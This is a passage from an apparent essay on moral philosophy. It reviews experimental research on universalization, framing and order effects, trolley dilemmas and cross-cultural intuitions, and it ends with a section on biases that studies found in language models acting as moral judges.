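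Levine and colleagues think people ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to act, rather than if everyone acted. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but most people don't want to be dentists, so the freedom is harmless. Let *U*(0) be how well things go if nobody acts, and *U*(*n*) how well they go if all *n* people who want to act do so. In the model, the chance that someone finds the act acceptable is

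1 / (1 + *e*^(*τ*[*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)] + *β*)),

where *τ* is how strongly the difference between the two worlds affects their judgment and *β* is their general tendency to condemn. The more harm the freedom would do, the closer the chance gets to zero.

Another experiment helps distinguish Kant's view from Hutchins's. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil. If all the fishermen used it too, the fish would die, but John's business would not suffer, so his policy would not defeat itself. About 71% of participants thought John could acceptably use the oil when the fishermen weren't interested in it, compared with 42% when they were. Participants seem to have considered everyone's losses, as Hutchins recommends, rather than whether John's policy would defeat itself.

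However, most people did not universalize consistently. When participants judged the hook story repeatedly with different numbers, 55% always accepted John's act and 18% always condemned it. Only 27% changed their answers, mostly when the fish would start to die. People also explain some wrongs in other ways. When asked about acts such as hitting someone, people accepted the harm as a convincing explanation of why the act was wrong in 90% of responses, and accepted the bad results of everyone doing it as one in 52%. Many people may therefore object to the push because it harms the man rather than because they fear general chaos.

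The story stated what would happen to the fish, so these participants did not have to work it out. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) left participants to imagine more of the consequences. They showed people 39 short videos in which eight characters queued for water and one left the queue. One group of 49 people judged the act, and another group of 50 estimated how things would go if everyone felt free to do the same. These estimates matched a computer simulation quite well (correlation 0.84). For 64% of the people who judged the act, the simulated result of everyone leaving the queue helped predict their answers.

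But the estimates also changed when the layout stayed the same and only the queue-jumper's success varied. People seem to have started from what they had just seen instead of imagining the whole crowd. That is understandable, since *How do People Universalize?* describes such a world as extremely complex to represent, because each person plans while anticipating everyone else's plans. It would probably be even harder to imagine this for a health service, which has far more people than a queue of eight.

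Universalization may be a quick way to guess what everyone would agree to. *Resource-rational contractualism* argues that people rely on rules and other shortcuts because they cannot negotiate over everything. Le Pargneux (2025) reviews experiments on this idea in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*. In one story, a stranger offers someone a large sum to paint a neighbour's house blue without permission. People were more willing to accept this if the money could compensate the neighbour. When researchers varied the stakes, about a third of participants always followed the property rule, a third always imagined a bargain, and a third switched between the two.

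In other stories, such as one about colleagues sharing a taxi and deciding whom to drop off first, people's moral judgments favoured whoever had more bargaining power. An agent that imagines what everyone would agree to may therefore build existing inequalities into a rule that looks impartial.

### Convenient descriptions

Hutchins admits that thought experiments are prone to motivated reasoning. An agent chooses both how to describe its act and what to predict would follow, so it can adjust either until the rule suits it. The trader might test "releasing less waste than the river can absorb" instead of "polluting a river", and then choose a high estimate of how much the river can absorb. The trader need not be lying, because it may find the convenient estimate more plausible.

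Agents can also exploit a rule once others have accepted it. If a rule let doctors kill one patient to save five, a doctor who wanted a kidney for his sister could look for four other patients to save so that the rule would allow the killing. Hutchins expects both people and AI systems to find such loopholes. Someone who tests a rule by imagining that everyone uses it honestly will miss them.

### Simple rules and real trials

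Hutchins's preference for a simple, well-supported code limits such errors, and testing rules in practice would too. The transplant rule supports this caution. With the invented figures, it could save at most four lives per 100,000, while fear might lead to 20 or more deaths. An agent that cannot tell how frightened people would be has good reason to keep the ban on killing.

Simplicity doesn't always favour caution, though. Hutchins accepts an exception for self-defence, even though "never kill" is a simpler rule, and "kill one to save five" is simple too. The argument also makes the ban depend on the lottery's effects. If a society ran the lottery for years, saved many lives and frightened nobody, this objection would disappear. Harris thought we could respect such a society. Anyone who thinks it wrong to kill an unwilling donor, even when nobody else is afraid, needs a different argument.

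Trying a rule in practice can show that a plausible guess about its effects is wrong. *Organ donation in Germany* reports, citing recent research, that opt-out systems do not differ significantly from opt-in systems when countries introduce them without other reforms, though many people would expect more donations if everyone were a donor by default. Spain doubled its deceased donations in less than a decade with the help of good laws, medical leadership and a national logistics network.

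But trials can be hard to interpret. *Are you an organ donor?* (Stein, 2026) reports that US transplant teams may now approach families who have not yet decided whether to continue life support, which the rules used to forbid. The change might produce more organs, or it might make people afraid to register as donors. Hospitals can compare donations before and after, but other things are changing too. *Trust Issues in Kidney Transplants* (San Bernardino American News, 2026) had already linked a fall in donations to mistrust. The government was also trying to close an organisation accused of continuing plans to take organs from patients who showed signs of life (*US moves to shut a Kentucky organ donation group, citing safety failures*, ABC News, 2026). If donations fall further, it will be hard to tell how much the new rule contributed.

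Nobody could try the transplant rule without killing people, and even then the effect might be hard to detect. In a country where about 1,000 people in every 100,000 die each year, four extra deaths in every 100,000 would be a rise of 0.4%, which an ordinary change in the flu season could hide. The rule could be simulated without harming anyone, but the results would depend on how much fear the programmers assume.

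Hutchins also treats history as a long series of trials, in which groups with better codes cooperated more effectively and either outcompeted other groups or had their ideas adopted by them. But a group can also succeed by robbing its neighbours, so its success is poor evidence that its code would be good for everyone. Even after a perfect trial of a limit on waste, the trader and the conservationist would still have to decide how much weight to give the fish.

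## How reliable verdicts on imagined cases are

Hutchins tests moral rules on stories about runaway trains and organ transplants. Philosophers have long done the same, and any agent could use the method to persuade another. The trader might describe a case, get the conservationist to agree on a verdict, and then argue that only the trader's rule explains it. The argument works only if the verdict is good evidence. The conservationist might have judged the case differently if the trader had worded it differently, or might act differently in a real emergency. If two groups of people disagree about the man on the footbridge, there may be no way to tell which is right.

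### The order of the stories

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, asked whether training protects people from irrelevant influences. They gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same cases in different orders. One pair of cases was pulling the lever and pushing the man, and another was snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer your own. The order changed the philosophers' ratings about as much as it changed the comparison groups' ratings.

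The order of the cases also seemed to change which principles the philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect is, roughly, the view that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers, 62% accepted it after considering the cases in one order and 46% after considering them in the other.

*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) tested whether philosophers' verdicts shift less when they think for longer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but their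 verdicts shifted just as much. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems did no better, and neither did those who said they already had stable opinions.

Ratings of the lever case changed most. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral, participants gave it an average of 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they had just read about someone killing a man by pushing him or dropping him through a trapdoor. The average verdict went from mildly good to mildly bad. The average rating of the push changed only from 5.5 to 5.2.

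Learning may explain some of this. A person who reads about the footbridge first may notice that pulling the lever kills somebody too. But if learning were the whole explanation, philosophers who had seen all the same cases should have accepted the same principles whatever the order, and in the 2012 study they didn't. This part of the evidence is weaker, though, because in the 2015 study the philosophers accepted the doctrine about equally often after either order (59% and 62%).

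### "Saved" or "die"

Wording can matter even more than order. In a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease will kill 600 people unless somebody acts. One programme will certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving no one. Most people (72%) chose the first programme. When Tversky and Kahneman instead said that 400 people would die under that programme, only 22% chose it.

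Schwitzgebel and Cushman used similar problems in 2015. The table shows the share of participants who preferred the gamble in the first such problem they saw.

| | "Will be saved" | "Will die" |
|---|---|---|
| **Philosophers** | 32% | 79% |
| **Other academics** | 43% | 83% |

The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people who answer this way may be reasoning well. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" that at least 400 will die, so the certain programme really would sound better in the first wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the next problem, but the answers there moved closer to an even split. They also think experts on framing would have known the numbers were exact. Their first reply isn't conclusive, because participants may have wanted to be consistent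 with their previous answer.

Philosophers may be somewhat less susceptible to framing effects in other cases. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one story, a man on a pier could make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark would then kill a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more readily that he should do so when the statement ended with the swimmers being saved than when it ended with the fisherman being killed. Philosophers showed no significant effect of this wording, though they did in a version of the disease problem. Across all five stories, framing affected both groups, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them. In reply to a reader, Horvath and Wiegmann granted that the shark result would not remain significant after a correction for testing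 several effects.

In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 participants to estimate how much framing affects moral judgments. Each experiment described the same options in terms of either good outcomes or bad ones. In experiments that gave each version to different people, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary). Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing, probably because journals prefer striking results, and correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.22.

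Suppose a yes-or-no question divides people evenly overall. By a standard conversion, an effect of 0.50 means that about 61% say yes under one wording and 39% under the other, while an effect of 0.22 means 55% and 45%. The philosophers' answers in the table shifted far more than is usual in these experiments, with an effect of about 1.1. The disease problem and its close variants supplied about 85% of the results that McDonald and colleagues combined, so we can learn much less from their average about how people judge a theft or a broken promise.

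### How many verdicts would change

Demaree-Cotton (2014) argues in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that framing effects can be real and still leave most moral verdicts unchanged. In one experiment she reviews, by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, participants read about a man called Nick who lies about a defect to sell his car, either to a stranger or to a friend. Lying to the friend was judged worse by 88% of those who read about the stranger first, but by only 66% of those who read about the friend first. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton concludes that about 78% of the verdicts would have been the same in either order. Averaged over all the significant effects she found, the figure is about 80%. She thinks this may be reliable enough for people to trust a moral intuition until they find a reason to doubt it.

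McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their minds. The 22% is a minimum, because people who change in opposite directions cancel each other out. In Nick's case, 12% gave the minority answer in one order and 34% in the other. If nobody would have given that answer in both orders, 46% of verdicts depended on the order, so we can be sure only that at least 54% did not.

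To find out how many people change their moral judgments when a case is framed differently, researchers have to show the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four kinds of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of moral judgments.

Several influences may also act on a verdict at once. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this and says that nobody has studied how they combine. If three independent influences each had a 20% chance of determining a verdict, at least one would do so about 49% of the time. Nor does 80% stability imply 80% accuracy, since a verdict that never changes may be wrong every time.

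Researchers mostly test framing on hard cases, however, and people probably waver less over easy ones. Demaree-Cotton notes that, outside ethics, framing has little or no effect on strongly held attitudes. In several trolley experiments, the order of the stories changed verdicts on pulling the lever but not on pushing someone off the footbridge. In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's views about which features of a case matter morally. If that holds more widely, people's principles may be steadier than the weight they give each principle.

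Unsteady weights would still make verdicts less reliable. Nadia only narrowly forbade the injection for the patient with days to live, so a wording that made killing sound slightly less bad could reverse her verdict, even if she never doubted either principle.

### What a story leaves out

Even a stable verdict may not apply outside the story. The philosopher James Wilson explains the problem with two terms from medical research. A trial has *internal validity* if the treatment caused the result, and *external validity* if the result also holds for patients outside the trial. Similarly, people may be right about an imagined case and still go wrong when they apply their verdict to a real one.

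Stories often stipulate things that nobody could know. The bystander on the footbridge is certain that the man's body will stop the train, whereas a real bystander would have to guess. Let *p* be the chance that it works. If he pushes, the man dies and the five others die with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected number of deaths is

1 + 5(1 − *p*).

In the footbridge case, a bystander can push a man in front of a train that will otherwise kill five people. If the push is sure to kill the man and has probability *p* of stopping the train, it saves lives on average only if *p* is greater than one fifth. Many readers may privately doubt that one man could stop a train. If they reject the push for that reason, their verdict is not evidence about whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Similarly, approving of the push in the story does not commit someone to approving of it on a real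 bridge.

Stories also leave out most of the detail. Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who doubts that morality consists of general principles, argued in 1985 that a real case always has features that an imagined one lacks, and that any of them could change the verdict. In the trolley problem, for example, the five workers might have ignored a warning, or the man on the other track might have been promised that no train would come. The objection seems too strong if it rules out every comparison, since real cases also differ from each other in countless ways and people still use one to learn about another. But anyone who applies a verdict from a story to a real case has to check whether the missing details matter.

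In *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*, Jakob Elster (2011) considers two objections to cases that involve ray guns or invented creatures. The first is that moral principles are meant to guide action in this world, so other worlds are irrelevant to them. The second is that our intuitions about such worlds are unreliable. Psychologists have raised a similar worry about ordinary trolley problems. According to *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, mental processes suited to everyday life may work badly in unusual settings, or people may think about unusual cases in an unusual way. But the same article describes an experiment in which people distinguished between the lever and the footbridge in the usual way when the victims lost jobs, income or property instead of their lives, so this pattern, at least, doesn't depend on imagining deaths.

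Researchers can also use less exotic cases. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* offers dilemmas based on historical events, which participants found more realistic and engaging than trolley problems.

### Mice and electric shocks

Few experiments have compared what people say about a dilemma of this kind with what they do when they face one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students, one at a time, into a laboratory with two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said whether they would press the button.

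Of the students who only read about it, 34% said they would leave the button alone, but only 16% of those who faced the mice did. All the students had also judged ten stories about sacrificing one person to save several. Their answers helped predict what they said about imaginary mice, but did not significantly predict what they did with real ones. Students who had approved of sacrifice in the stories did report less doubt and less discomfort about the mice.

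The students had some reason to be suspicious, and on average they were 55% sure that no shock would come. Bostyn and colleagues found that allowing for this made no difference to the results. Colman (2019) objected that the experiment measured choices rather than moral judgments. A student might have thought it wrong to shock the single mouse and done it anyway.

The evidence that stories fail to predict behaviour is also weaker than it looks. Each extra point of approval for sacrifice, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 for imaginary mice and by 1.35 for real ones. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied to critics that the experiment would almost certainly have detected a link for real mice if it were as strong as the one for imaginary mice. But the published figures imply a margin of error from about 0.7 to 2.7 for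 real mice, which includes 2.14, so the two links may have been equally strong.

Later experiments did find a link between people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas and their real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third person, and this time the shocks were real. Their hypothetical answers moderately predicted their choices, according to the study's abstract. Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the link "only very modest".

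After watching the people receive the shocks, the participants faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain fairly. Some let the two people suffer because the two would at least have each other, and some did nothing because they did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. Trolley stories leave little room for reasons like these. Researchers usually classify intervening as "utilitarian" and doing nothing as "deontological". *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises this habit because it takes a disputed theory of moral psychology for granted, and the participants' reasons support that criticism.

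In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) tested 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley questions four or five years earlier. This time they decided which of the other participants' one-dollar bonuses a trolley would destroy. Their earlier answers helped predict these choices. The link is impressive after so many years, but losing a dollar is very different from the deaths imagined in the original questions.

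So people's verdicts on imagined cases are connected to their behaviour, but probably only weakly. Hutchins's agents need to know whether others will keep to a code, and a record of what an agent has done would be better evidence of that than its verdicts on trolley cases.

### Which verdicts people share

Joshua Knobe, one of the founders of experimental philosophy, reviewed about two decades of experiments and concluded that people's philosophical intuitions mostly do not vary much with their culture or situation (Knobe 2021, *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*). He had expected them to vary a great deal, and said he had no idea why they don't.

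Knobe argued in 2019 that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly similar across demographic groups, citing 30 studies with a total of 12,696 participants. Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accused him of cherry-picking and listed many studies that found differences by culture, age, gender or personality. Knobe replied in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that even these studies show surprising similarity. Their list gives his reply some support. One of the largest moral studies on it, with 8,778 participants, has a title that begins *Intuitive Moral Judgments Are Robust*. In a study that large, even a very small difference between men and women can be statistically significant.

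Trolley experiments in different countries suggest that both sides are partly right. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) compared 327 Russians with 332 people from the United States, Britain and Canada. Each participant judged 30 stories in which somebody sacrifices one person to save five. In both samples, men and women alike thought harm was worse when it was caused by acting rather than failing to act, as a means rather than a side effect, and with physical contact rather than without it.

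Overall, Western men were more willing to sacrifice one person than Russian men were, while women in the two samples did not differ. Men were more willing than women, and younger people were more willing than older people. But culture, gender and age together accounted for only about 12% of the variation between individuals. For the classic lever case, Arutyunova and colleagues cite earlier figures of 81% approval in the United States, 63% in Russia and 52% in China.

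In a 2022 study of 45 countries by Bence Bago and colleagues, people in Western, Eastern and Southern countries all judged a sacrifice more harshly when the killer used physical force. The distinction between acting and failing to act may be less widespread. In small experiments, with about 30 people each, rural Maya judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect, as Westerners do, but they judged harmful acts and omissions about equally. Nobody knows whether other small societies would answer the same way.

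These results suggest that most people, like Nadia and Tom, respond to several of the same features of a case but differ in how much sacrifice they will accept. This supports Hutchins's argument, which depends more on agents sharing principles than on their sharing verdicts, but it doesn't show whether the Americans or the Chinese are right about the lever.

Agreement between the Americans and the Chinese would not show that their answers were reliable either. Knobe points out that intuitions can be stable across groups even when people disagree within each group. In his reanalysis of a large cross-cultural study of free will, 47% of participants thought a person could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything, and 53% thought not. Even if every culture were divided this way, about half of all participants would be wrong.

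In many subjects, people can check a method against answers they know by other means. Galileo's contemporaries, for example, could point his telescope at a distant building and then walk over to look. The philosopher Robert Cummins observed that philosophical intuitions lack such a check. This may also explain why expertise protects philosophers so little from error. Chess players who misjudge a position tend to lose the game, which gives them feedback that philosophers don't get when they misjudge an imagined case.

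### Language models as judges

Language models can supply verdicts on thousands of cases in the time a person needs for one, but they have biases of their own. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave the same moral dilemmas to four models and to samples of people in the United States. The models favored inaction more strongly than the people did.

Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. A model with this bias could give opposite advice about the same situation. For example, if someone discovers that a friend is cheating on an exam, it could answer "no" both when they ask whether to report the friend and when they ask whether to keep quiet. The human participants did not tend to do this. Cheung and her colleagues found the same biases with everyday dilemmas from Reddit. They compared models before and after the training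 that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely cause.

Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg (2025) found that language models' moral choices could change when the labels on the options changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments, and newer ones may not share these biases. Models are also easier to test than people. A researcher can give the same model both wordings hundreds of times without earlier answers affecting later ones, whereas a person who has seen one version of the disease problem may be influenced by it when answering the other. But models learn from human writing, so if their answers matched most people's view that the push is wrong, that would add little evidence for the view.

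### What imagined cases are good for

Frances Kamm, a philosopher whose work relies heavily on imagined cases, defends them by comparing them with laboratory experiments. A physicist who wants to see how gravity alone acts on a feather removes the air, even though feathers normally fall through it. Real moral cases also mix many factors, so Kamm finds artificial cases useful because they leave so much out. To learn whether a factor matters, she compares two cases that differ in that factor and are otherwise as similar as possible.

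On a seven-point scale, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants rated pushing a man in front of a train 5.3 on average, dropping him through a trapdoor 4.5, and diverting the train with a lever 3.7. The doctrine of double effect treats the push and the trapdoor alike, because both use the man's death as a means. But only the push involves physical contact, which seems to explain about half of the gap between the push and the lever. Without the trapdoor case, we might have attributed the whole gap to the wrongness of using someone as a means.

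Some participants apparently made that mistake. Among the non-philosophers, 60% of those who had read about the push accepted the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had read about the trapdoor. Contact had made the push seem worse, and they may have adopted a principle that explained the difference by something other than contact.

Few people would say, after thinking about it, that touching the victim matters as much as these ratings suggest. Yet Bago and his colleagues found that physical force affects verdicts around the world. People can therefore agree on a verdict partly because of a feature that most of them would not defend, and an AI system without a body might have no reason to share that verdict.

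Shelly Kagan, another moral philosopher, doubts that comparing two cases can show how much a factor matters elsewhere. In 1975 James Rachels imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead so that they can inherit. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. The men seem equally bad, and Rachels inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die. Kagan called this kind of inference the "additive fallacy" because it assumes each factor adds the same amount to how wrong an act is in every case.

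How much a factor matters may depend on the other factors present. Killing an attacker in self-defence seems no worse than letting him die, but killing a passer-by seems much worse than letting one die. So Nadia can agree that Smith and Jones are equally bad and still think a lethal injection is worse than switching off a ventilator. Kamm herself accepts that a factor can matter in one context and not in another. Philosophers can allow for this by repeating each comparison in many settings, but they will then need many more verdicts, including some on cases where people waver.

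Imagined cases can still rule out some codes. If people with very different lives condemn an act, and keep condemning it when the wording and order of the cases change, they have good reason to reject a code that permits it. Killing a patient to free a hospital bed is presumably such an act, though hardly anybody proposes a code that would allow it. The lever case is a poor basis for a rule because a reader's verdict on it may depend on what they read just before.

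Agents can also use imagined cases to find out where they disagree, without assuming that anyone's verdict is correct. Nadia and Tom could start with a case on which they agree and change one detail at a time, such as the patient's pain or the time left to live, until their verdicts differ. They should then repeat the cases in reverse order and describe each outcome both as a death and as relief from pain. If Nadia forbids an injection in one order and allows the same injection in the other, neither she nor Tom has reason to treat either verdict as evidence.
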